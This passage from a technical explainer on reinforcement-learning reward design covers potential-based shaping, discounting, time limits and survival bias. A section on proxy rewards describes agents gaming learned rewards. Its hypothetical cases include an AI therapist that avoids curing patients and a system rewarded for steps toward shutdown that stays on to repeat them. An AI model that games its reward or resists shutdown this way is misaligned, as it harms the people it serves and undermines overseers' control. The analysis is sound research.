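The formula has to use the same discount as the algorithm. If the designer leaves it out and gives a reward of $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, an agent that stands still receives nothing, while one that paces receives $1 - 0.9 + 0.81 - \cdots \approx 0.53$, so the shaping favours pacing even though both behaviours are equally useless. If the potential also depends on the action, the shift differs between actions in the same state. The agent then has to add the potential back to its estimates before comparing them, as *Useful Policy Invariant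 Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains.

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant or shifting them, may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless. The bonus of 1 per step would be safe in a corridor where the agent can't turn round, but the designer would have to know that it can't. Unsafe shaping is still common, for instance in research on autonomous driving.

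The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original training objective, but that objective may already be wrong. In the boat race with a penalty of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the route that strands half the boats had a higher discounted sum of rewards. It would still rank higher under any potential-based shaping.

### How an episode ends

Many tasks end after a finite number of steps, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't shrink to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The second goal is better, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the shaped rewards are 900 for the first and 109 for the second. Shaping favors the first goal for any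 $\gamma$ above 10/99.

Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero, but then the potentials of the states just before the end cause the same problem. Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves it. The last transition then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up, or adds back what it has lost. In the corridor, the final potential was already zero because the distance at the goal is zero.

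The same rule applies when a training run stops at a time limit and the algorithm treats the stop as a real ending. The final state then needs a potential of zero, though it can keep its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it in another run. If the algorithm estimates the reward that would have followed, it should use the ordinary potential, because the estimate already contains the term that cancels that potential.

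Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback when the only reward is for reaching the goal. As *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, every failed episode then has the same return, whether the agent stopped next to the goal or never left the start. That paper leaves the final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee to get a stronger effect on learning speed.

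Molinghen, Delecluse and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search*, use the leftover term in another way, apparently unintentionally. Their agent improves a solution to a routing or scheduling problem by choosing which kind of small change to try next. They derive an ideal reward from potential-based shaping, with an original reward of zero, $\gamma = 1$ and a potential equal to minus the solution's cost. Each reward is then the drop in cost, and the total is the first solution's cost minus the last's. This is a sensible objective because the final solution keeps its potential, not because of the invariance theorem. If the final potential were zero, every policy would earn the same total from a given start, since there was no original reward to preserve.

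### Paying for means as if they were ends

A natural choice for $\Phi(s)$, which Ng and colleagues suggested, is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$. In practice, a designer approximates it, for example from the distance to the goal. However, a small change in how the designer uses $\Phi(s)$ removes the guarantee that the added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

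Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a proxy reward that pays the agent for being in a valuable state. They score a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. The value $V_*(s)$ is then the total by which an optimal policy's rewards, starting from $s$, exceed its own long-run average. With $r$ as the true reward, a proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

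$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ allow for rescaling and shifting, which don't affect the ranking of policies. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the proxy treats value as if it were reward.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state the reward is 0, and moving succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$, so the agent usually remains there for a long time. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can stay indefinitely. Moving from there leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy always moves and averages $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$ per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and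 stays, averaging −1.

For example, let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, with a conflation of 5 percent. The values below are calculated starting from the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the big reward is one step away. An agent that always moves averages only about 1.02 per step under the proxy, since it spends nearly all its time waiting. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal averages 3.9. Maximising the proxy therefore gives a true average of −1 per step, when 0.97 was possible. With these numbers, any conflation above about 2 percent has the same result.

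By the general theorem, for any minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, however slight, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof needs only $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. Because these bounds depend on $\beta_*$, the theorem shows that any such minimum is disastrous in some environment, not in every one. In a given environment, a small enough conflation can be harmless, as 1 percent would be here.

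Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make it sensitive:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

No policy can collect $M$ more than about once in a hundred steps, so even a small payment on every step can outweigh it.

This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because potential-based shaping adds the difference in value between two states, whereas the proxy adds the value itself. In the three-state example, shaping with $\Phi = V_*$ and no discount would add 97.1 for arriving at the instrumental goal, about 2 for moving on to the terminal goal, and −99 for returning to the common state. It would add nothing for staying at the instrumental goal, so the reward there would still be −1 per step. Over $T$ steps the added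 rewards average $[\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)]/T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows, so shaping leaves every policy's average reward unchanged. The conflated proxy, however, rewards the agent again for each step it spends at the instrumental goal.

Rewarding a means to the objective is not always a mistake, as the penalty for thirst in Hungry Thirsty showed. But Singh's team chose that penalty by measuring fitness in the environment itself.

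### Learning the mistake from human choices

A designer can write a conflated reward by hand, but an algorithm can also learn one from people. In a common method, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices. It assumes that the probability of choosing stretch $h$ over stretch $h'$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{h} \hat r - \sum_{h'} \hat r\Big),$$

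where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The formula counts only the rewards within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also look ahead, and add the value of the state where each stretch ends. Somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream, for instance, may dislike vegetables and be thinking of their health.

The simplest comparison is between two single moves from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states where the moves lead, but the algorithm models it as depending on their rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, completely conflating the two. In the three-state example, this gives the worst possible result whenever $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$,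 a threshold of about 1.01 when $\epsilon = 0.01$. Comparing longer stretches produces a mixture of reward and value.

Something similar happened in a 2018 study of agents trained on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect the reward for completion only once, but it could stand on the rung indefinitely. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window. Marklund and colleagues suspect a different fault contributed to this behavior, since the agent also seemed to receive learned reward for nearly catching him.

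Their other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that short periods of resisting a compulsion are good, and then keep asking for short periods without building up to a cure, because a cured patient leaves. If the goal is for a system to shut down, rewarding steps towards shutdown may give it a reason to stay on and repeat them. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and the team doubts that a real learned reward would be an exact mixture of $r$ and $V_*$, but the arcade games suggest that the problem can arise without an exact mixture.

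### Safe shaping can still be slow

Policy invariance concerns only the best policy, so it rules out one source of metric gap but does not limit the optimisation gap. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for a learner that keeps a table of values, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on the updates as starting the table at $\Phi(s)$. Under the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects.

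Whether the agent can use the guess depends on the rest of the set-up, including its initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the best possible potential, $V^*$, on a 25-by-25 grid. Every optimal action then earned a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action earned a negative reward. The agent learned quickly and settled when its initial estimates were 0.01, but when they were 1 or −1, it hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every untried action looks better than the right one, and if they start too low, the first poor action the agent tries looks good.

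Their analysis also explains a fault in the distance potential. If all estimates start at zero, a positive shaped reward raises the agent's estimate for an action after the first try. One step from the goal, stepping away gave a shaped reward of −0.8, as it should. But 20 steps from the goal, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping away gives $0.9 \times (-21) + 20 = +1.1$. An agent that tries this direction first may keep repeating it, even though stepping nearer would give 2.9.

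Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential as a remedy. Adding 20 makes the two rewards −0.9 and +0.9. But the goal's potential must stay at zero, so the reward for the last step becomes $1 - 19 = -18$. The return over the whole route is still correct, but the agent receives a large penalty when it first reaches the goal. They therefore warn that the method is less useful where episodes are short or where it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

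### Potentials that change during training

Since the ideal potential is $V^*$ and the agent is trying to learn $V^*$, it could use its current estimate as the potential, which would then change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential can preserve the optimal policies, provided that each step adds $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$, so that the same value of the potential is used on entering a state and on leaving it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

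Bahrpeyma cautions that practical systems can break the condition. Many algorithms store past transitions and learn from them again later. If the program recomputes the arrival term with the current potential but keeps the old departure term, the sum no longer telescopes. Recomputing both terms is valid at any one moment, but the agent then faces a series of slightly different problems.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, take the second route. At training step $n$ they set

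$$\Phi^{(n)}(s) = \eta \max_a Q^{(n)}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{(n)}$ is the current estimate of each action's value and $\eta$ is a number to tune. They prove that learning with a table converges if $\eta$ lies between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The final estimates differ from the unshaped ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so the best action in each state is the same.

They then tested the method on 40 Atari games, with seven settings of $\eta$ and five runs of each. The typical score, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 45 to 60. Scores improved by more than 10 percent in 21 games and by more than 100 percent in 5, and fell in 6. But the proof doesn't cover the runs that produced these gains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it holds for positive values of $\eta$ only up to about 0.005, while the tests used values from 0.5 to 10 and did best at around 2. The counts for individual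 games also compare ordinary training with the best of six non-zero settings, which would favour the new method somewhat even if $\eta$ had no effect.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from guidance. For a simpler learning rule, Adamczyk and colleagues show that their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $1+\eta$ and dividing the rewards by the same number, so $\eta = 2$ would triple the learning rate. The rule in the Atari tests has further effects, but it would still be useful to compare it with a baseline whose learning rate has been retuned.

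### Bonuses for exploration

Unlike a distance potential, an exploration bonus doesn't require the designer to know where the goal is, because it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. (Entropy bonuses instead reward randomness in the choice of action.) One widely used method, random network distillation (RND), trains a neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely seen, and the size of the error serves as the bonus.

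Such a bonus depends on the agent's whole history and in general is not a difference of potentials, so it can change which policy is best. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent finds a source of endless random novelty, such as a screen of static, and stays to watch it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a version in Montezuma's Revenge that researchers call "dancing with skulls", where an agent trained with RND seeks out danger.

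Several methods make a bonus safe to use. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) rewrites it as a potential that is zero at the last step, so the agent loses all its accumulated bonuses when the episode ends. A later generalisation subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. A third method keeps the bonus in its original form but gradually reduces it to zero, so the agent finishes training on the real reward.

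Forbes and colleagues tried all three conversions in Montezuma's Revenge, and none beat the plain, unsafe RND bonus. When the bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the agent never scored a point. A later subtraction has to be larger to offset the discount, and after 1,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 23,000 times the original bonus, which overwhelmed learning. Subtracting each bonus after a short delay worked better, but still worse than RND. With the fading bonus, the agent did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. Both subtraction methods preserve the optimal policies throughout training, and the fading bonus does so once it reaches zero, but the agents didn't find those policies.

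ADOPS changes the bonus less than potential-based conversions do. The agent keeps separate estimates of the future game reward and the future bonus. When an action is worse than the current policy by game reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus if the original bonus would make the action look at least as good. When an action is at least as good by game reward, ADOPS raises the bonus if the original bonus would make the action look worse. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based conversions don't allow, and the agent can keep receiving it until training ends.

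The proof that this preserves the optimal policies assumes accurate value estimates and an algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Value estimates are poor early in training, so the team also tested a version that introduces the correction gradually. Over 20 runs each, both versions beat the earlier safe methods. Only the gradual version did statistically significantly better than plain RND ($p = 0.038$), and the correction was only partly applied for much of its training.

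## Discount factors, time limits and episode endings

Bonuses and shaping rewards change the rewards an agent receives. A designer can also change what the agent learns without changing its rewards, by discounting later rewards more or less steeply or by ending episodes at a different point.

### Two reasons to discount

Sometimes discounting is part of the task. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe two such cases. In one, a later reward is worth less, as with money that could have been earning interest. In the other, something outside the agent's control can stop the run at any moment. Suppose a robot's owner switches it off with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, whatever the robot does. The robot is still running $k$ steps later with probability $\gamma^k$, so its expected undiscounted total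 reward equals the discounted sum.

Most benchmark tasks fit neither case, and designers discount because it makes learning easier. Discounting keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. It also makes a table of values converge, because each full round of exact updates shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Finally, it reduces the noise that distant rewards, which depend on many random events, add to the estimates. A high $\gamma$ slows learning, because the experience an algorithm needs grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. The planning horizon is also roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Most Atari agents use $\gamma = 0.99$, a horizon of about 100 steps, while *Observe and Look Further* (2018) modified the learning rule so that its agent could use 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000.

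Researchers who discount for these reasons still care about the undiscounted score. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that if researchers run the same algorithm with two discount factors, they can't tell from the theory which of the two optimal policies is better. Reporting undiscounted scores, as Atari researchers do, at least puts all agents on one scale. Castro asks researchers to report both the training and the evaluation discount.

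The code often mixes the two objectives as well. In actor-critic algorithms, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. In theory, the actor's update at step $t$ should be weighted by $\gamma^t$, because later steps contribute less to the discounted sum. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) note in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that practitioners usually omit this weight but keep the discount in the critic. One possible explanation is that practitioners want the undiscounted total, for which the weight would always be 1. The critic's discount would then be a compromise that biases the estimates but makes them less noisy and easier for a neural network to represent.

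### When the discount picks the wrong reward

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 that arrives after 1 step and a reward of 3 that arrives after 12.

| Discount factor | Value of 1 after 1 step | Value of 3 after 12 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | The early reward |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.62 | The late reward |

The choice switches where $\gamma = 3\gamma^{12}$, so $\gamma = 3^{-1/11} \approx 0.905$. Whether the switch is an improvement depends on the performance metric. If scoring stops at step 10, the late reward does not count, so the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ scores 1 and the agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ scores 0. If scoring continues past step 12, the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ still scores 1, but the agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ scores 3.

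The metric gap expresses this loss as a formula. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the performance metric $F$ and $\pi^*_l$ is the best under the training objective, then

$$\Delta_F = F(\pi^*) - F(\pi^*_l).$$

With scoring up to step 10, the gap is 0 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 at $\gamma = 0.95$. With longer scoring, it is 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0 at $\gamma = 0.95$. A higher $\gamma$ can match an undiscounted score less closely when scoring stops early, because the discounted sum has no deadline and the agent may plan for rewards that arrive after scoring has stopped.

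Van Seijen and colleagues measured the gap in three small gridworlds, where the agent had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. In each, they scored the agent on the undiscounted reward it collected in 12 steps.

- In the first, the agent had to accept a small loss to reach a large reward later. High discount factors gave the smaller gap.
- In the second, a large and a small object lay in different places. With a high $\gamma$, the best policy went for the large object first, which made the whole route too long to finish in 12 steps. With a low $\gamma$, it picked up the small object on the way and had time for everything.
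- In the third, wind pushed the agent to the left 40 percent of the time, whatever it did, and it had to weigh the risk of landing on a negative object against a longer detour. An intermediate $\gamma$ was best. No value closed the gap completely, because the right action depended on the time left and the best policy for the discounted sum ignores the clock.

This result doesn't require the deadline. The team found a similar dependence on $\gamma$ when they considered scoring the second gridworld by the number of steps needed to collect everything.

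### Why low discount factors fail in practice

Practitioners rarely use low discount factors, even though these may sometimes be best. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that low values make the best policy harder to learn, and they built a task in which this was the only possible problem.

The task is a chain of 50 states with an exit at each end. One action usually moves the agent left and the other usually moves it right, and only the exits give rewards. Going left is best in every state at any discount factor. The performance metric is 1 if the learned policy goes left everywhere and 0 otherwise, so the metric gap is always zero. The algorithm updates every state and action in turn, which removes the problem of exploration, so a score below 1 could only come from the way it estimates values.

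With a separate table entry for each state, the agent learned the right policy at every discount factor. The team then used function approximation, in which states share adjustable numbers, as they do on a large scale in neural networks, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Groups of 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states shared numbers, in overlapping patterns that could still represent the correct values exactly. Final performance collapsed when $\gamma$ fell below a threshold, which was higher for larger groups.

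The team concluded that a low $\gamma$ causes trouble because it makes the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, vary greatly in size between states. The usual explanation is that a low $\gamma$ makes the gaps too small, but two tests counted against it. Multiplying all the rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger, barely changed the results. Neither did adding 100 to all the values, which makes the gaps much smaller relative to the values. In a simplified chain where actions never slip and only the left exit gives a reward, the gap is multiplied by $\gamma$ with each step away from that exit. Across 48 steps it shrinks by a factor of 1.6 when $\gamma = 0.99$, but by about 45,000 when $\gamma = 0.8$. An approximation error that is harmless near the exit can then reverse the choice of action at the far end.

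To test this idea, the team stored values on a logarithmic scale, which makes the gaps more even, and the collapse on the chain disappeared. They also tried the method on Atari with DQN, the 2015 agent that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network. In a search on six games, ordinary DQN did best with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the logarithmic version with 0.96. Discount factors of 0.5 and below gave no further improvement, perhaps because the other settings had been tuned for 0.99. The team doubts that a smaller metric gap alone explains the good results at 0.96, so the Atari scores are weaker evidence about the metric than the gridworld results.

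### Tasks that never end

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They argue that discounting combined with function approximation usually doesn't determine which policy is best in continuing tasks, which don't divide into episodes. Routing internet traffic and controlling the temperature of a data centre are examples of such tasks.

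An optimal policy is usually defined as one whose discounted return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. With function approximation it often can't, and then there may be no policy that meets the definition.

For example, suppose a machine alternates for ever between states A and B but can't tell them apart, so it must use the same action in both. Action $x$ earns 1 in A and nothing in B. Action $y$ earns nothing in A and 1.1 in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are:

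| Policy | Discounted return from A | Discounted return from B | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $x$ | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always $y$ | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

Policy $x$ is better from A and policy $y$ is better from B, so neither is optimal from both states. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, since every mixture does worse than $x$ from A and worse than $y$ from B.

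A designer could choose between $x$ and $y$ by comparing only their returns from the agent's starting state. If the agent starts in A, $x$ ranks higher, although $y$ earns more reward in the long run. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that never ends, and that the agent may never return to its starting state.

It seems more sensible to weight each state by the share of time $d_\pi(s)$ that the policy spends there. But then the discount factor has no effect on the ranking, because

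$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v^\gamma_\pi(s) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s) = \bar r(\pi),$$

where $v^\gamma_\pi(s)$ is the discounted return from $s$, $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward there and $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward per step. In the example, the machine spends half its time in each state, and a tenth of the mean of its two returns is 0.50 for $x$ and 0.55 for $y$, the same as the averages in the table.

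Despite this equation, an ordinary discounted algorithm may not maximise the average reward, because Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state. Naik and colleagues give an example with a single decision, where going left earns 1 at once and going right earns 2 after five steps. If both routes return to the start after five steps, going right earns twice as much per step, but Q-learning prefers left whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.84.

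Raising $\gamma$ far enough would fix this example. Any problem with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor above which the optimal policy also has the highest average reward. However, the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and algorithms become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. On one small grid, Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83. Q-learning converged more slowly above it and settled on worse policies below it. They also show that the critical value changes with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even within one family of environments. Below the critical value, a small increase in $\gamma$ can make the policy worse, so a designer can't simply raise it until performance stops improving.

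### The average-reward alternative

Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward $\bar r(\pi)$ directly. Each policy has a single average reward, so there is always a best policy among those the agent can represent. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward it receives. State values are then measured relative to the average, as in Marklund and colleagues' analysis, and can stay finite without a discount.

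Other researchers have taken up the recommendation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a study of programs that learn to set prices, uses average reward because of Naik and colleagues' argument. *RVI-SAC* (2024) and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapt Soft Actor-Critic, a deep learning algorithm that normally uses discounting, to average reward. If every test run has the same length, the usual undiscounted score is average reward multiplied by the number of steps, so training on the average should leave a smaller metric gap.

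But average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. Two robots that end up walking equally well have the same average, even if one of them broke a window on the way. The problem is worse in tasks that end. If the end of an episode is modeled as a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing, every policy that reaches it averages zero. Dewanto and Gallagher avoid this by linking the end of each episode to the start of the next. A discount factor above the critical value needs no such change, and it distinguishes between policies with equal long-run averages.

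Average reward is also harder to work with, because updates no longer bring the estimates closer together by a guaranteed factor and the theory depends on whether every policy eventually settles into the same connected group of states. In *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs*, Hong, Chae and colleagues (2024) therefore solve an average-reward problem by solving a discounted one with a carefully chosen $\gamma$. The total reward their algorithm loses over $T$ steps, compared with the best possible average, grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues for average reward but accepts that a discount factor near 1 can succeed, particularly when action gaps are large.

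The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", is too sweeping. Many algorithms that directly adjust a policy maximise the expected discounted return from a given distribution of starting states, and this objective defines a best policy among those the agent can represent. Naik and colleagues reject it as a poor description of a continuing task, but that does not mean that no objective exists. They also accept that episodic tasks have a natural objective in the total reward per episode, though they would treat very long episodes as effectively continuing tasks. Their argument is strongest for an agent that runs indefinitely and whose first hours matter no more than any others.

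### When training runs out of time

Even in a continuing task, designers usually stop each training run after a fixed number of steps and restart from a different state, so that the agent sees a variety of situations. How the algorithm treats these stops can change the training objective.

Q-learning and many other algorithms don't wait for the end of a run to learn. After each step they move the estimated value of the old state towards a target $y$, which they calculate from the reward $r$ and the estimated value $\hat v(s')$ of the new state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. The correct target is

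$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has really ended,}\\ r + \gamma \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step and could continue forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every state has a value of 100. If a time limit cuts the episode off and the program treats this as a real ending, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100. The same state may come up early in one episode and last in another. An agent that can't observe the elapsed time can't tell these cases apart, so its value estimate settles somewhere between 1 and 100.

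Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, say that how to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, the agent should be able to see how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state as if the run had continued.

They compared both remedies with standard practice on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost 1, and episodes lasted three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that was told the remaining time stayed where it was unless it had time to reach a goal, which is the best policy for three-step episodes. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit headed for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best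 policy without a time limit.

The team saw a similar contrast with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the robot could see the time remaining in a 300-step run, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. This is a good policy if the designer wants distance after 300 steps, but the robot would have fallen if the run had continued. With bootstrapping at the time limit, a Hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

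Mistakes in handling time limits can do more damage as an agent improves, because a robot that keeps falling over rarely reaches the limit. In Pardo and colleagues' tests on some walking tasks, standard agents at first improved about as fast as agents that could observe the remaining time, but levelled off as they began to survive until the time limit.

Other teams have found the same benefit with different algorithms. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Reda, Tao and van de Panne found that bootstrapping at time limits helped most with two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily than the others tested. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that bootstrapping raised total reward by about 10 to 20 percent for simulated four-legged and other walking robots, on both flat and rough ground.

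### Rewards that favour surviving or dying

The sign of the ordinary rewards affects whether the agent favors a real ending, because ending the episode means giving up whatever rewards it would have received by continuing.

Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step and an extra 10 on reaching the exit, which is 20 steps away. It can also jump into an adjacent pit, which ends the episode after one step. Without discounting, reaching the exit gives a total of −10 and jumping into the pit gives −1, so the agent jumps. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the totals become 10 and 0, and the agent heads for the exit. If the designer adds 2, each step in the maze gives 1, and the agent does best by wandering forever. Adding a constant changes the best policy here because it rewards or penalises longer episodes. In a task that never ends, it would raise every policy's discounted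 return by the same amount and leave the best policy unchanged.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier (the discriminator) learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. If $D$ is the classifier's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and another, $\log D$, is never positive.

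In their example, an expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, these two moves earn about 0.3 and 0.48, so an agent that copies the expert gets a discounted return of 0.77 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that goes back to the first state once before finishing earns almost nothing for the backward move, but it collects the 0.3 twice and gets 1.06. The reward meant to teach imitation therefore favours repeating moves over copying the expert. Under the negative formula, the agent instead tries to end the episode early, even when the expert would have kept going.

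*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these faults survival bias and termination bias, and proposes rewards that can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a reward of this kind can still fail. Early in training, the classifier easily identifies the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode quickly. They let the classifier learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending no longer has a value of zero by default. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that the danger is greatest when an episode can end in several ways, since heavy penalties may lead an agent to end it as quickly as possible without completing the task.

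Designers also reward survival on purpose. Walking robots in simulation often earn a fixed bonus for every time step on which they haven't fallen. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, ten times each, and tested every policy without the bonus. The default value of 1 did much better than the others. Trained without a bonus, the walker fell forward, which earns some reward for forward speed. Trained with a bonus of 5, it kept its balance and never took a step. Because the team left the bonus out of the tests, the scores measured walking. If they had included it, the motionless walker would have collected 5 points per time step.

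### Counting a lost life as the end of the game

In many Atari games the player has several lives, and the game ends when they lose the last one. DQN's training procedure nevertheless treated each lost life as the end of an episode. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), an attempt to reproduce the DQN results, notes that this choice was essential to the agent's performance even though the original paper hardly discusses it.

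Ending the training episode when a life is lost works the same way as the survival bonus. Nearly all rewards in Atari games are positive, so an ending with no further reward is a loss, and the agent learns to protect each life as if it were its last. *Observe and Look Further* describes the resulting agent as risk averse. This usually helps, since losing a life is rarely useful. But if scoring stops after five minutes, a player with lives to spare may do better to give one up for points, and an agent trained this way can't learn to do so. The next life also doesn't start afresh. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, it begins with the bricks the previous life left standing.

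When training episodes end at each lost life, the training objective is the discounted reward before the next lost life, while the performance metric is the score for the whole game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that DQN and two of its successors, Rainbow and IQN, were trained and scored this way. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper by Castro, Moitra and colleagues on a software library for such agents, compares ending episodes at a lost life with ending them at the end of the game, over five runs each. The choice could change reported scores dramatically, though less for DQN than for the newer agents. Ending on a lost life helped in some of the simpler games, but earlier work had found that it did harm in others.

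Castro returned to the question in 2025, training DQN with and without the life-loss rule, again with five runs of each. He found that this one option could have a large effect on performance. He writes that it changes the environment's dynamics as the agent experiences them, and therefore the problem the agent is solving. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tests a related option with a more recent agent on three games. The episode continues after a lost life, but the algorithm records the lost life as the end of an episode. The paper concludes that results with this option are not comparable with results without it.

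A reader of a paper may be unable to tell which rule applied, because common software libraries have different defaults. Castro reports that the option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3. Two researchers who use different libraries can therefore run the same algorithm on the same game with default settings and train their agents on different objectives.

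## Rescaling, clipping, normalising and regularising rewards

Designers also transform rewards, usually to keep them in a range that suits the learning algorithm. Only some of these transformations leave the best policy unchanged.

### Multiplying rewards by a constant

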